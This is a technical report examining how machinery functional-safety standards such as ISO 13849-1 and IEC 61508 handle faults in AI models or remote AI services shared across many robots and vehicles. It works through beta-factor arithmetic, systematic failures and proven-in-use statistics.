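# Whether machine safety standards cover AI software shared by many machines

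## What machine safety standards assess and what shared AI software is

Machinery safety standards set out methods for designing machines that do not injure people. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the most widely followed ones, and manufacturers, safety authorities, employers and trade unions can all help write them. The methods developed around presses, saws and robot arms, and a designer applies them to one machine, or one type of machine, at a time. Many robots and vehicles now run copies of the same trained AI model or depend on the same remote service. A fault in that software is present in all of them, even if different companies built them and they never come near each other.

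### How a designer shows that one machine is safe

The basic machine safety standard is ISO 12100. The American National Standards Institute's web store still listed the first edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), as the most recent in June 2026. A draft second edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps the method and adds material on software, remote updates and AI. The standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of that harm and its severity. The designer first defines the limits of the machine (its purpose, foreseeable misuse, the space it needs and its expected lifetime), then identifies the hazards, estimates the risk of each, decides whether that risk needs reducing and, if so, reduces it. The designer repeats these steps until the remaining risk is tolerable.

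In January 1979, the automated inventory system at a Ford plant in Michigan was not working properly, and Robert Williams climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand. The arm of a one-ton robotic transfer vehicle, which was still running, crushed him to death from behind (Posch, 2026, *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*). A designer following ISO 12100 would have to list "a worker enters the rack because the automation has failed" among the tasks, because the assessment covers correcting malfunctions as well as normal operation. The designer would then address the hazard in a fixed order, starting with inherently safe design, such as a lighter or slower vehicle or a layout in which nobody needs to enter the rack. Where design is not enough, the designer would add safeguards, such as a fence with a gate that stops the vehicle when it opens. Instructions and warnings deal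 only with the remaining risk, because people do not always follow them.

The gate that stops the vehicle performs a safety function, meaning a function whose failure can immediately raise the risk. The designer has to decide how reliable the control system must be in performing that function, and there are two scales for this. ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels (PL), from a to e, and IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SIL), from 1 to 3 for machinery. To find the required PL, the designer can ask whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether people are exposed seldom or often, and whether they could get out of the way. The storage rack roughly fits the case of serious injury, rare exposure and little chance of escape, which requires PL d.

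Each level corresponds to a band of PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure of the safety function per hour.

| Performance level | Corresponding SIL | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| e | 3 | below 10⁻⁷ |

At the weak end of PL d, a machine that runs 4,000 hours a year would lose the safety function about once in 250 years. To reach PL d, the designer must also meet requirements on the control system's structure, how well it detects its own faults, and how its software is developed.

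A risk assessment under ISO 12100 covers one machine. Several machines count as one only if they are arranged and controlled to work as an integral whole, such as a production line. Two hundred robots in two hundred warehouses do not fit that description, even if they run identical software. Severity is also estimated for one machine at a time. Designers can consider whether a single hazardous event would hurt one person or several, but if the same software fault hurts one person in each of ten factories, the method treats this as ten events with one victim each. The information for a risk assessment should include the accident and malfunction history of similar machinery, and ISO cautions designers against reading a clean history as a sign of low risk. Designers can learn from other machines this way, but they are not assessing what those machines might do together.

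### Kinds of standard and their legal force

ISO sorts machinery standards into three types. ISO 12100 is a type-A standard, which sets out concepts and principles for all machinery. Type-B standards each cover one aspect of safety or one kind of safeguard across many machines. ISO 13849-1, which defines performance levels, is a type-B standard. Type-C standards contain detailed requirements for a particular machine or group of machines, and they take precedence where they differ from a general standard. The type-C standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Posch explains that its first part is for companies that make robots and its second is for those that build complete systems around them.

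An ISO standard gains legal force only when a law, a regulator or a contract attaches consequences to it. In the European Union, the law sets broad safety requirements, and the European Commission can list a standard in the EU's *Official Journal* as a way of meeting them. A manufacturer who builds to a listed standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the machine meets the legal requirements covered by that standard unless they have evidence to the contrary. Manufacturers may choose another route, but then they have to prove that the machine meets the requirements. In the United States, workplace inspectors can cite an industry standard as evidence that employers knew of a hazard, even where no regulation requires employers to follow the standard. Buyers also often write standards into purchase contracts. What a standard leaves out therefore matters, because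 a manufacturer can follow it fully and gain the presumption without ever having checked for a fault that its machines share with others.

### Random and systematic failures

Engineers divide failures into two kinds. The first, random hardware failure, comes from physical wear or chance. For example, a relay's contacts weld together after some hundreds of thousands of operations, and the relay can no longer cut the power. Nobody can predict which relay will fail next, but tests on many relays give a failure rate per hour, and engineers add up such rates to calculate PFH.

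A systematic failure comes from a fault in specification, design or software. Suppose a programmer enters a speed limit in the wrong unit, so that a mobile robot does not slow down near people when it travels in reverse. Although no part has worn out, the robot will fail every time it reverses towards someone, and so will every other robot with that program. ISO's draft requires designers to make both the probability of random hardware failures and the likelihood of systematic failures sufficiently low, but only random failures have an hourly rate that can be measured in the ordinary way. The standards rely mainly on careful development, review and testing to guard against systematic faults.

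Developers describe a trained AI model's errors with percentages, which resemble rates of random failure but depend on the mix of situations the model meets. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that a robot which acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements. If the training images contained almost no kneeling people, the model may miss a kneeling worker, and an identical copy that receives the same image will miss the worker too, unless the model is designed to add randomness to its output. By the definitions above, that is a systematic failure, and the 1% will change when the robot moves to a workshop where people kneel more often.

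Hsu (2026), in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap*, argues that robot safety frameworks were made for deterministic systems in controlled environments, and so do not suit machines that make their own decisions in changing environments. The criticism fits the 2010 edition of ISO 12100 better than the draft revision. The draft lists "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of AI among the reasons a machine may malfunction, and includes limits on the use of AI, such as the kind of data used in training, among the things the designer should record. Both the criticism and the revision concern how one machine behaves, whereas the question of sharing would arise just as much if ten thousand robots ran the same deterministic program.

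### Four ways of sharing AI software

In this report, a shared AI component is a trained model, AI software module or remote AI service that many machines depend on. Its fleet is all the machines in service that depend on it, regardless of who made or operates them.

The plainest form is one model copied into many machines. Google DeepMind released such a model in November 2026; Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, the kind that turns camera images and instructions into motor commands. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), reported a trial at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany, where the humanoid robot Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them for the production line. It succeeded 96% of the time, though DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts.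 (This is a rate of finished tasks. Most failures of that kind drop a bracket or leave it in the bin, and the figure cannot be converted into a PL.)

The copies can run on robots with different bodies. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a smaller version from July 2026 that runs on the robot itself and adapts to a new two-armed robot within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* page advertises an "intelligence layer to power any kind of robot". The model doesn't have to be a robotics product. Rachman and colleagues write that general-purpose frontier models now show an "astonishing ability" to run robots. Adaptation changes some of what a model does, so two robots with a common parent model may not share every fault, and nobody can tell how many they share by looking at the outside of the machines.

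A supplier can also sell a perception module, software that recognises people, vehicles or obstacles, to several manufacturers. Mobileye does this for driver assistance in cars. Each manufacturer assesses its own product, and a customer who buys two brands to avoid depending on either may get the same module in both.

With a remote planning service, the machine sends images and requests over a network and receives a plan. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2 is designed for this role and is available to developers through the company's online platforms. It works out the steps of a task, hands each one to the model that moves the robot, and tracks progress. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) stress that such a model must time its decisions to the speed of the physical world. A slow answer can therefore be a fault, just as a wrong one can. If the network goes down,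 all the robots that rely on a shared remote planner lose it at once, while a robot with its own copy of the model keeps working.

According to Parada, ER 2 can detect people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. If a designer relied on that stop to protect people, it would be a safety function and would need a PL or SIL like any other. The usual alternative is a safety layer, a simpler and separately assured controller that limits or stops whatever the AI commands.

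Finally, one update can go to all units, so machines whose owners had installed different versions can all be running the same one a day later. ISO's draft has a new clause on remote updates. An interlock keeps a machine from running while its guard is open, and the clause gives the example of an update that changes the interlock state the controller expects from locked to unlocked. Under the clause, someone must validate any update that can affect safety, the people affected must be told beforehand, and a connection lost partway through must not create a hazard. These rules are sound for the machine that receives the update, but the clause does not require trying an update on a few machines before sending it to the rest.

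### Three questions about one fault

"Can one fault make many machines fail?" runs together three questions that need different evidence and have different remedies.

Designers often give an important safety function two channels, parallel paths that can each carry it out, so that one still works if the other breaks. Suppose a robot has two cameras and two computers, both running the same model for detecting people. If one camera breaks, the fault shows up quickly because the channels disagree. But if the model fails to detect a kneeling worker, both channels miss the worker and comparing them reveals no fault. This is a common-cause failure. Existing standards address such failures by having designers estimate the beta factor, the share of one channel's failures that would also affect the other. It is less clear whether this estimate, developed largely for hardware, is meaningful for two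 copies of a model.

One software fault can make many machines err in the same way at different times. Each robot works until it meets the condition that triggers the fault. If that condition is a worker kneeling in front of the robot, one robot may cause an accident in March and another may cause one in a different country in June. Each accident looks like a local event, and the connection appears only if somebody collects the reports and knows which software the machines share. The failures are still correlated, because they occur together more often than independent ones would. Reporting and recall are very useful here because there is time to act between the first accident and the last.

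One fault can make machines that share AI software fail at the same moment. The fault could be a service outage, a bad update or an expired security certificate. Reporting comes too late to prevent this, and the machines' protective reaction may itself be the problem. ISO requires that the loss of a network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation, and for most machines the obvious response is to stop. Stopping is safe for one robot in a fenced cell, but not for several hundred vehicles in traffic at once, as robotaxi stoppages have shown.

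Some arithmetic shows why the figures for a single machine cannot answer this last question. Suppose 10,000 robots run during the same 4,000 hours each year, and each loses a safety function at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the weak end of PL d. The expected number of failures in the fleet is

10,000 × 4,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 40 per year.

If the failures are independent, about forty robots fail each year, scattered across sites and dates. If every failure instead comes from one common service that takes down all the robots together, the chance of that happening in a given year is 4,000 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.4%. All 10,000 robots then fail in the same hour about once in 250 years, and in most years none fail. The long-run average is still forty a year, and each robot has the same PFH as before. A certificate for one robot would be equally correct in both cases, but a hospital or a fire service would prepare for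 them quite differently.

The cases come from three groups of machines: industrial robots, mobile robots such as driverless warehouse trucks, and automated road vehicles. Rachman and colleagues note that most of the roughly five million industrial robots in use still repeat a single task, so for them a shared model is mainly a future prospect. Shipments of humanoids, about 2,500 in 2024, were projected to reach around 82,000 in 2026. Automated vehicles already operate as fleets with common software. They also come under different rules, with their own functional safety standard (ISO 26262) and, in many countries, type approval, in which an authority's approval of a design covers every unit built to it.

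## How common-cause failures are counted inside one machine

The PFH on a robot's certificate is calculated, because observing it would take 250 years. The designer splits the control system that performs a safety function into subsystems, usually the sensors, the logic and the switches that cut the power, then works out a PFH for each and adds them up. If a subsystem is not reliable enough, the designer can add a second channel. How much this helps depends on how often a single cause disables both channels, which designers express as the beta factor (β). It ranges from 0, where the channels fail independently, to 1, where they always fail together.

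### From a gate switch to a performance level

Under ISO 13849-1, last revised in 2023, the designer combines four inputs: the structure of the subsystem, the reliability of each channel, the share of failures that tests detect, and the precautions against common-cause failures.

ISO sorts subsystem structures into five categories by their resistance to faults and their behaviour after a fault. Categories B and 1 have a single channel. The designer can claim at most PL b with ordinary parts (Category B) and PL c with "well-tried" parts (Category 1). DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), the German statutory accident insurers' account of the revision, notes that complex components do not qualify as well-tried, which presumably rules out any computer running a neural network from Category 1. In Category 2, test equipment checks the single channel, normally at least 100 times as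 often as the safety function is needed, and the limit is PL d. PL e requires Category 3 or 4, where a second channel still performs the function after a single fault. A Category 4 subsystem must also perform the function when undetected faults accumulate.

For the reliability of a channel, the designer needs its mean time to dangerous failure. Take the switch on the gate of the Ford storage rack. Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, give two million operations as the point by which a tenth of the switches of one common type will have failed dangerously. If workers open the gate ten times an hour for 4,000 hours a year, the switch operates 40,000 times a year, and its mean time to dangerous failure is

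10 × 2,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 500 years.

The figure means that about two in every thousand such switches fail dangerously each year, not that any switch will last that long. ISO lets the designer count no more than 100 years for a channel (2,500 in Category 4), so that nobody reaches a high PL with one very reliable part and no redundancy. An AI vision model has no equivalent figure, because processing images does not wear it out.

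Diagnostic coverage is the share of failures that tests catch. Coverage below 60% counts as none, and 99% or more counts as high. The designer uses the category, the reliability and the coverage to read the PL off a chart. The chart assumes a service life of 20 years and a β of 2%. The designer may use it for a redundant subsystem only after scoring enough points for precautions against common causes.

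IEC 62061 provides equations instead of a chart, and the designer reads the SIL off the same hourly scale as the PL. The two methods usually give somewhat different results for the same circuit. ISO describes its own chart method as inflexible and some of the IEC results for two-channel systems as very conservative.

### What a second channel is worth

For two identical channels without automatic tests, a common approximation is

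PFH ≈ (1 − β)²λ²T + βλ.

Here λ is the rate at which one channel fails dangerously, per hour, and T is the time between inspections, when somebody finds and repairs any failed channel. The last term, βλ, is the rate of failures that strike both channels at once. The term before it covers two separate failures. By time t after an inspection, a given channel has failed on its own with a probability of about (1 − β)λt, and the other then fails at a rate of (1 − β)λ. Either channel can fail first, so the combined rate is 2(1 − β)²λ²t, which averages (1 − β)²λ²T over the interval T.

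Suppose λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour, T is one year (8,760 hours) and β is 2%. The independent part is then about 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour and the common part is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The common part makes up 70% of the total, even though only one failure in fifty is shared. The table gives results for other values of β.

| β | Independent part | Common part | PFH | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
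| 0 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 114 times |
| 2% | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 35 times |
| 10% | 7.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 times |
| 50% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 times |
| 100% | 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | none |

On the numbers alone, the subsystem is in the PL e band when β is 2% and in PL d when β is 10%. At 100% it is on the boundary between PL d and PL c, the same as a single channel. Hauke and colleagues write that a β of 10% or more almost completely removes the benefit of redundancy. That is slightly too strong for this example, where redundancy still gives a ninefold improvement at 10%, but most of the possible gain is lost.

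The common part dominates only if failed channels are found reasonably soon. Periodic inspections of this kind are unusual for machinery, according to ISO. If nobody checked either channel for the full 20 years, the independent part would rise to 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ and exceed the common part. The two parts are equal when the interval between checks is about 2.4 years. Most two-channel controllers compare their channels automatically many times a day, which makes the independent part very small, so the common part, which β sets, is nearly all of the total.

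If both channels run the same person-detection model, and the model's errors are the only dangerous failures, both channels miss the same people. That makes β equal to 1, so the independent part disappears and the PFH equals λ. The second camera and computer add no protection against the model's errors, though they still protect people if a lens breaks or a power supply burns out.

A real machine has both hardware and model failures, so it makes more sense to keep β at 2% for the hardware and add a separate rate for the model. Suppose the model dangerously misses a person once in 100,000 hours. The PFH is then 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ for the hardware plus 10⁻⁵ for the model, and the hardware contributes less than 0.3% of the total. Adding a third and a fourth computer with the same model would leave the 10⁻⁵ unchanged. This calculation is not part of the standards, which assign no failure rate to software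 faults.

Two cameras mounted a metre apart receive different images, and the model may detect in one what it misses in the other. For a given fault in the model, the true β may therefore be well below 1. But the table shows that even if the channels shared only one model error in ten, the second channel would lose most of its value.

### Why diagnostic tests help less with a shared model

The β method used across industry comes from IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard from which IEC 62061 derives. A committee draft of its sixth part, IEC (1997), sets out the reasoning at length. Many common-cause failures do not strike every channel at the same instant. If a cabinet overheats, for example, one computer may give out many minutes before the other, and a test that runs every minute can stop the machine in between. Designers may therefore use a smaller factor, β_D, for failures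 that the tests can detect. With λ_DU for the rate of undetectable dangerous failures and λ_DD for the rate of detectable ones, the common-cause rate becomes

βλ_DU + β_Dλ_DD.

Identical models that process the same image go wrong on the same frame, which leaves no time between failures for a test to detect the first. A self-test would also find nothing, because the processor and memory are working correctly and the program is running as its developers built it. A missed worker therefore belongs entirely in the equation's term for undetectable failures.

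IEC's method also makes the simplifying assumption that in systems with three or more channels, a common cause always disables all of them. For hardware this overstates the problem, since an overheated cabinet may leave one of three computers working. The *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, extends the β model to correct for the number of channels. However, when three channels run copies of the same AI model, IEC's pessimistic assumption is close to accurate.

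### What the Markov formulas add

In March 2026 ISO published a technical report, ISO/TR 13849-3, with formulas that designers may use in place of the chart. The formulas come from Markov models, which list the states a subsystem can be in (both channels working, one failed and unnoticed, one under repair, both failed) and assign a constant hourly rate to each change of state. The chart came from the same kind of modelling, but with several of the values fixed in advance. With the formulas, a designer can enter a β other than 2%, a service life other than 20 years, different test intervals, or two channels of unequal quality.

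ISO also extends the idea of a common cause to Category 2, where one event can disable both the working channel and the equipment that tests it. Soft errors, which are passing upsets in a chip's memory or logic, do not enter the rate from which the designer calculates common-cause failures, presumably because such an upset strikes one chip at a time. (ISO (2026), a draft revision of the companion standard ISO 13849-2, adds an annex on soft errors and a table of transmission errors.)

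Although β can now vary, entering 100% for two channels with the same AI model would be wrong. ISO states that "The PFH calculation addresses random hardware failures only." A β of 100% would mean that every hardware failure in one channel, such as a broken relay or burnt-out processor, also occurs in the other, which is false for two separate computers. The model's errors would still be missing from λ. The new formulas make the hardware figure more accurate but do not extend it to other kinds of failure.

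### What earns points

A designer who uses the chart does not estimate β directly. ISO 13849-1 contains a list of eight precautions, each worth a number of points, and a redundant subsystem needs 65 out of 100. Hauke and colleagues explain that those who drew up the chart equated 65 points with a β of 2%. Their list comes from the 2015 edition:

| Precaution | Points |
|---|---|
| Protection against contamination or electromagnetic interference | 25 |
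| Diversity of technology, design or physical principle | 20 |
| Physical separation of the channels' signal paths | 15 |
| Protection against overload | 15 |
| Protection against other environmental conditions | 10 |
| Well-tried components | 5 |
| Failure analysis to identify common causes | 5 |
| Training in common-cause failures | 5 |

Designers get either all the points for a precaution or none. The 2023 edition describes the precautions in more detail, and DGUV mentions no change to the points or the pass mark in its account of that edition.

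Diversity is the item most relevant to a shared model, but the designer can do without it because the other seven add up to 80. A subsystem with neither diversity nor separation can still score exactly 65. The designer of the robot with two cameras and two computers running the same model could shield the electronics (25), separate the cables (15), guard against overload (15) and against heat and damp (10), analyse the possible common causes (5) and train the staff (5). The total is 75, so the designer may use the chart with its β of 2%. Nearly all of these precautions are sensible defences against the hardware failures that β describes.

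None of the eight items concerns whether the channels share a model, training data or a software supplier. A designer who pairs a camera with a radar could claim the 20 diversity points on physical principle even if one supplier's network interprets both signals, because the item covers technology, design *or* physical principle. A strict assessor might refuse the points to two channels with the same model. This is a reading of the wording, and ISO has not ruled on such a case. According to DGUV, the 2023 edition also calls for a documented engineering assessment in which designers eliminate typical common causes wherever possible or reduce their effects. An engineer who listed the causes carefully would very likely notice a shared model, but the subsystem would pass on points either way.

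The corresponding list in IEC 61508-6 is longer and more detailed. In the 1997 draft, logic channels earn 7 points for using different electrical technologies, such as a computer and a relay circuit, 20 for environmental testing, and 2 for having designers who did not communicate with each other. The designer adds up the points and converts the total to a value of β. Two items are closer to the question of sharing than anything in ISO's list. The first gives sensors and actuators 5.5 points for different electrical designs, with "different manufacturer (not re-badged)" as one example. The drafters evidently knew that two brands can sell the same device, and two robot makers who buy the same perception module are in that situation. The second gives points for a written procedure ensuring that staff trace the root cause of every component failure and inspect similar items for the same weakness.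 But both items concern devices and components, and neither extends to a trained model.

IEC said it knew of no data on common-cause hardware failures with which to calibrate the method, so it based the scores on engineering judgement. It also warned users not to treat the result as an overall failure rate that includes software. The published edition, IEC (2010), likewise limits the method to hardware-related common-cause failures. The draft of a third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), has the same limit, and its new methods for estimating β deal with redundancy on a single circuit board and inside a complex chip.

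In *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024) object that users cannot extend the 2010 edition's list of 37 questions, because IEC does not explain how it arrived at the scores. They propose 33 more questions, including whether different channels use separately developed embedded software and whether the hardware manufacturers are sufficiently independent. They also give AI as a reason to make the method extensible.

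Their scoring, however, shows why it is hard to put a shared program on such a list. β starts from a maximum of 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on the company's safety culture, and the answers can only reduce it, so it can never approach 1. If a company with a strong safety culture answers yes to every question on diversity except the one about software, the "no" raises β by 0.4 percentage points. This may be reasonable where software is one influence among many, but it misses the main cause of a shared failure in a robot whose two channels both depend on one model to recognise people. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method for the Analysis* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) instead adapts the β factor to software failures in digital instrumentation and control systems.

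### One safety function on one machine

The calculation covers less than the whole machine, because ISO assigns a PFH to each safety function separately. A mobile robot may have one function that slows it when a person approaches, another that stops it when the person is close, and a third that prevents it from restarting while anyone is in the way. If the same model detects the person in all three cases, the designer still calculates three PFH values, and none of these values shows that one missed detection could defeat all three functions.

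IEC's draft partly addresses this problem. Its guidance on safety-related systems that share functional elements uses a two-legged nursing robot as an example. Several layers of protection are supposed to keep the robot from colliding with people, and the analyst has to establish how independent those layers are. The guidance is in an annex on the probability of hardware failure, and it concerns the layers of one robot.

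These methods include no quantity for the number of machines. β relates channel A to channel B of the same subsystem, or a channel to its own test equipment. The designer enters the same λ, T and β whether the manufacturer sells one robot or ten thousand. Another company that builds a different robot around the same AI model will do its own calculation, with its own relays and cameras, and will have no reason to include the first company's machines.

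## How the standards treat a fault present in every copy of the software

The standards deliberately exclude software faults from the beta factor and PFH because they address software by other methods. Those methods support a serious argument that the standards already cover shared software, however many machines run it.

### The case that nothing is missing

The argument rests on the definition of a systematic fault, which engineers can eliminate only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar. Replacing the processor, motors and wheels of the robot whose speed limit was in the wrong unit would not stop it from reversing too fast towards people. Classifying the fault as systematic already implies that every copy of the program has it, so the classification and the remedy stay the same even if there are ten thousand copies.

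Engineers concentrated on random failures when safety functions consisted entirely of hardware, then turned to design and development faults as software took over, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The document is an unaltered Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions.

IEC 61508-3 applies to any program in a safety-related system and to the tools developers use to build it. The higher the SIL, the more development techniques it recommends and the harder it is to justify leaving one out. ISO 13849-1 has shorter software requirements and refers developers to IEC 61508-3 for embedded software at PL e.

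For the reversing robot, a developer would first write a safety requirement, for instance that the robot must not exceed 0.3 metres per second, forwards or backwards, while a person is within two metres. The developer then traces that requirement back to the hazard it addresses and forward to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Testers try speeds just below and just above the limit. They also measure whether their tests have executed every statement and branch of the program, which would reveal an untested branch for reverse travel. If the programmer has given each unit its own type, the compiler will reject millimetres where the program needs metres. A wrong unit would remain in the program only if all of these checks missed it, and once somebody corrects it, every copy of the corrected program is free of it.

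IEC grades the result as systematic capability (SC), from 1 to 4. SC 2 means that the developer took enough care for a SIL 2 function, provided that the buyer follows the supplier's instructions for using the program. Under IEC 61508-2, redundancy raises the grade only under strict conditions. Two channels that run the same SC 2 program stay at SC 2, because a single fault is likely to make both fail. Two SC 2 elements with different designs can together count as SC 3 if they are independent enough, but no combination can raise the grade by more than one level. The robot with two computers and one person-detection model scored enough points to pass under ISO 13849-1, but under IEC 61508-2 its second computer would get no credit for protecting against faults in the model.

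Sharing can make software safer. Suppose one in a hundred programs developed for SIL 2 still has a dangerous fault. If a hundred makers each write a program for a hundred robots, about a hundred of the 10,000 robots will have such a fault. If the makers instead buy one program together and test it until the chance of a dangerous fault is one in a thousand, the expected number of faulty robots falls to ten. Although either none or all of the robots would have the fault, the lower expected number is still an improvement.

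However, IEC does not require the extra testing. The SIL is based on the risk at one machine, so a program needs the same rigour whether it runs in ten robots or ten thousand. This is the weak point of the argument even for conventional software, because the standards assume that every copy has the fault but do not require more effort to prevent it when there are more copies.

### Buying software from another company

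Two robot makers who buy the same perception module do not each have to redevelop it. IEC offers three routes for using existing software in a safety function: the supplier followed IEC 61508-3 from the start, the software is proven in use, or an assessor examines afterwards a development that did not follow the standard. On every route, the software needs a safety manual in which the supplier describes the software's capabilities, its limits and the assumptions made about its surroundings.

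The manual for a person-detection module might specify standing adults within eight metres, indoor lighting and a camera between one and two metres above the floor. The maker of a taller robot, with its camera above that range, would then have to run further tests or find another module. *Use of Trusted and Verified Software Elements*, a guide to reusing software from the consultancy Risknowlogy, tells the buyer to identify the exact version, build and configuration, and to collect evidence from operation or tests. If the evidence falls short, the buyer adds tests or defensive measures.

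ISO 26262 has a similar arrangement for road vehicles, called the "safety element out of context". A supplier who does not yet know which cars will contain a component writes down assumptions about the car, including the safety requirements the component must meet, and develops the component to fit those assumptions. The carmaker later compares each assumption with the actual vehicle. If one is false, either the component or the car has to change.

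These rules exist precisely because many products use the same component, which counts in favour of the view that the standards have sharing in hand. But each check compares one component with one product. Both robot makers can stay within the manual without either learning that the other has the same module. IEC 61508-2 does expect a supplier who claims compliance to correct defects and to inform users when a defect affects safety, so news of a fault in one robot should reach the maker of the other through the supplier. For that to happen, somebody has to recognise the accident as the module's doing and report it. (Whether the supplier also has legal duties depends on the law, which in Europe means the rules on machinery.)

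The current edition of IEC 61508-3 dates from 2010. IEC circulated a draft of the next edition on 21 February 2025, and the vote closed on 16 May. In April 2026 a standards catalogue gave 14 September 2026 as the publication date, and in June a British catalogue still listed the IEC draft as current. The draft keeps an annex on systematic capability and a binding annex on the safety manual for software elements. Another binding annex covers confidence in the software tools that developers use offline, which could matter for programs that train models.

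### What years of use can show

In 2016, the IEC restricted the proven-in-use route to safety functions of SIL 1 or SIL 2. The software must come with a description that covers its previous use and meets the same requirements as the safety specification for a new program. The 61508 Association's *Technical Guide Proven in Use* (2023), which advises operators of process plants, calls the requirements "very demanding". Operators need at least a formal system for collecting reliability data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, and a way to judge from the data whether the equipment suits its new use.

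Omron's *Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software* explains that even with a long record of use, the designer must still observe the limits on hardware structure, calculate the random hardware failures and decide how the system reacts when it detects a fault. If the new conditions of use differ in any way from the old ones, the designer must also add analysis and tests.

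How long a record has to be is a matter of statistics. Suppose that a program loses its safety function at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing no failure in T hours is

e^(−λT),

which drops to 5% when λT is about 3. After T hours without a failure, one can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/T. Showing that a program meets the stricter end of the SIL 2 band, 10⁻⁷ per hour, takes 3 × 10⁷ hours, or 7,500 years for one robot that works 4,000 hours a year. A fleet of 10,000 robots needs nine months.

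Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* considers whether the stricter figure is reasonable. A designer whose own risk calculation requires only 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ could argue for using that figure instead, which would shorten the nine months to about seven weeks. But one component is only part of the safety function, and perhaps it should account for no more than a tenth of the failures allowed for the whole function.

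This is the first calculation to include the number of machines, and a larger number counts in the software's favour. But the calculation assumes a constant failure rate, whereas a systematic fault causes a failure only when particular conditions trigger it. If 9,900 of the robots work where nobody ever kneels, their hours contain no evidence about kneeling workers, and adding another 9,900 such robots would not help. The records may also be incomplete, because a robot that fails to detect a worker cannot record that failure. Unless the worker is hurt or complains, the log will show an uneventful hour.

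Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalls a claim that he evaluated for the US nuclear regulator between 2008 and 2010. A company said its software was fit for new reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. That record does not show whether a new reactor would give the software inputs that earlier users never produced.

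IEC acknowledges part of this problem. It warns in its specification that hidden internal states can change how a program runs even when the inputs are identical, and that proof from use can be difficult when the inputs are analogue. Camera images cause the same difficulty because they are measurements of light and almost never repeat.

Frequent updates make it even harder to build up an operating record for an AI model. If the supplier releases a new version each month, each robot contributes only about 333 hours to the record of any one version, and it would take a fleet of about 90,000 to reach 3 × 10⁷ hours before the next release. A maker who retrains a bought model on a few hundred examples for a new robot also creates a new version with no record of its own. The retrained version may still have the original model's faults, but the maker can no longer rely on the original's record as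 evidence of its safety.

### Software that its developers expect to be wrong sometimes

A conventional program has a fault when it departs from its specification, but a model that detects people has no complete specification. The choice of training data and loss function (the formula that scores the model's errors during training) takes the place of one. TR 5469 illustrates the difficulty with the goal "Detect all pedestrians on the road". The goal is clear enough, but nobody can list everything a pedestrian may look like, and a list of walking adults leaves out a person in a wheelchair. However, existing standards for person-detecting sensors define detection through measurable quantities, such as a certain number of pixels that return a value within a tolerance, and a developer can apply the same definitions to an AI model.

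Testing is also much less effective. In the speed program, a branch in the code handles reverse travel, and a tester can see whether the tests have entered it. Most neural networks contain no such branch for kneeling workers, so tests may execute every line of the code that runs the network without ever showing it a kneeling person. Developers can build that code to IEC 61508-3, and TR 5469 mentions certified software that converts a trained network into a program for a robot's computer. The certificate covers the conversion and execution, but the fault that all the robots share may be in the numbers the network learned.

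A fault in a trained model is also harder to correct. A programmer can fix the speed limit without changing the rest of the program, but adding images of kneeling workers and retraining the model can also change how it responds to other people, including those whom earlier training data were meant to protect. TR 5469 describes this as a problem of separating one behaviour from another. An update that solves a problem in one factory could therefore create a different one in all the others, so testers have to repeat the old tests and run new ones.

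The classical argument was that every copy of the software has the same fault and that rigorous development removes it. Copies of a learned model also share their faults, but rigorous development removes them only in part. A developer who releases a model with a known error rate has accepted that some errors will remain. The 2010 edition of IEC's standard advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, though IEC is reviewing that entry. Some other functional safety standards forbid AI outright.

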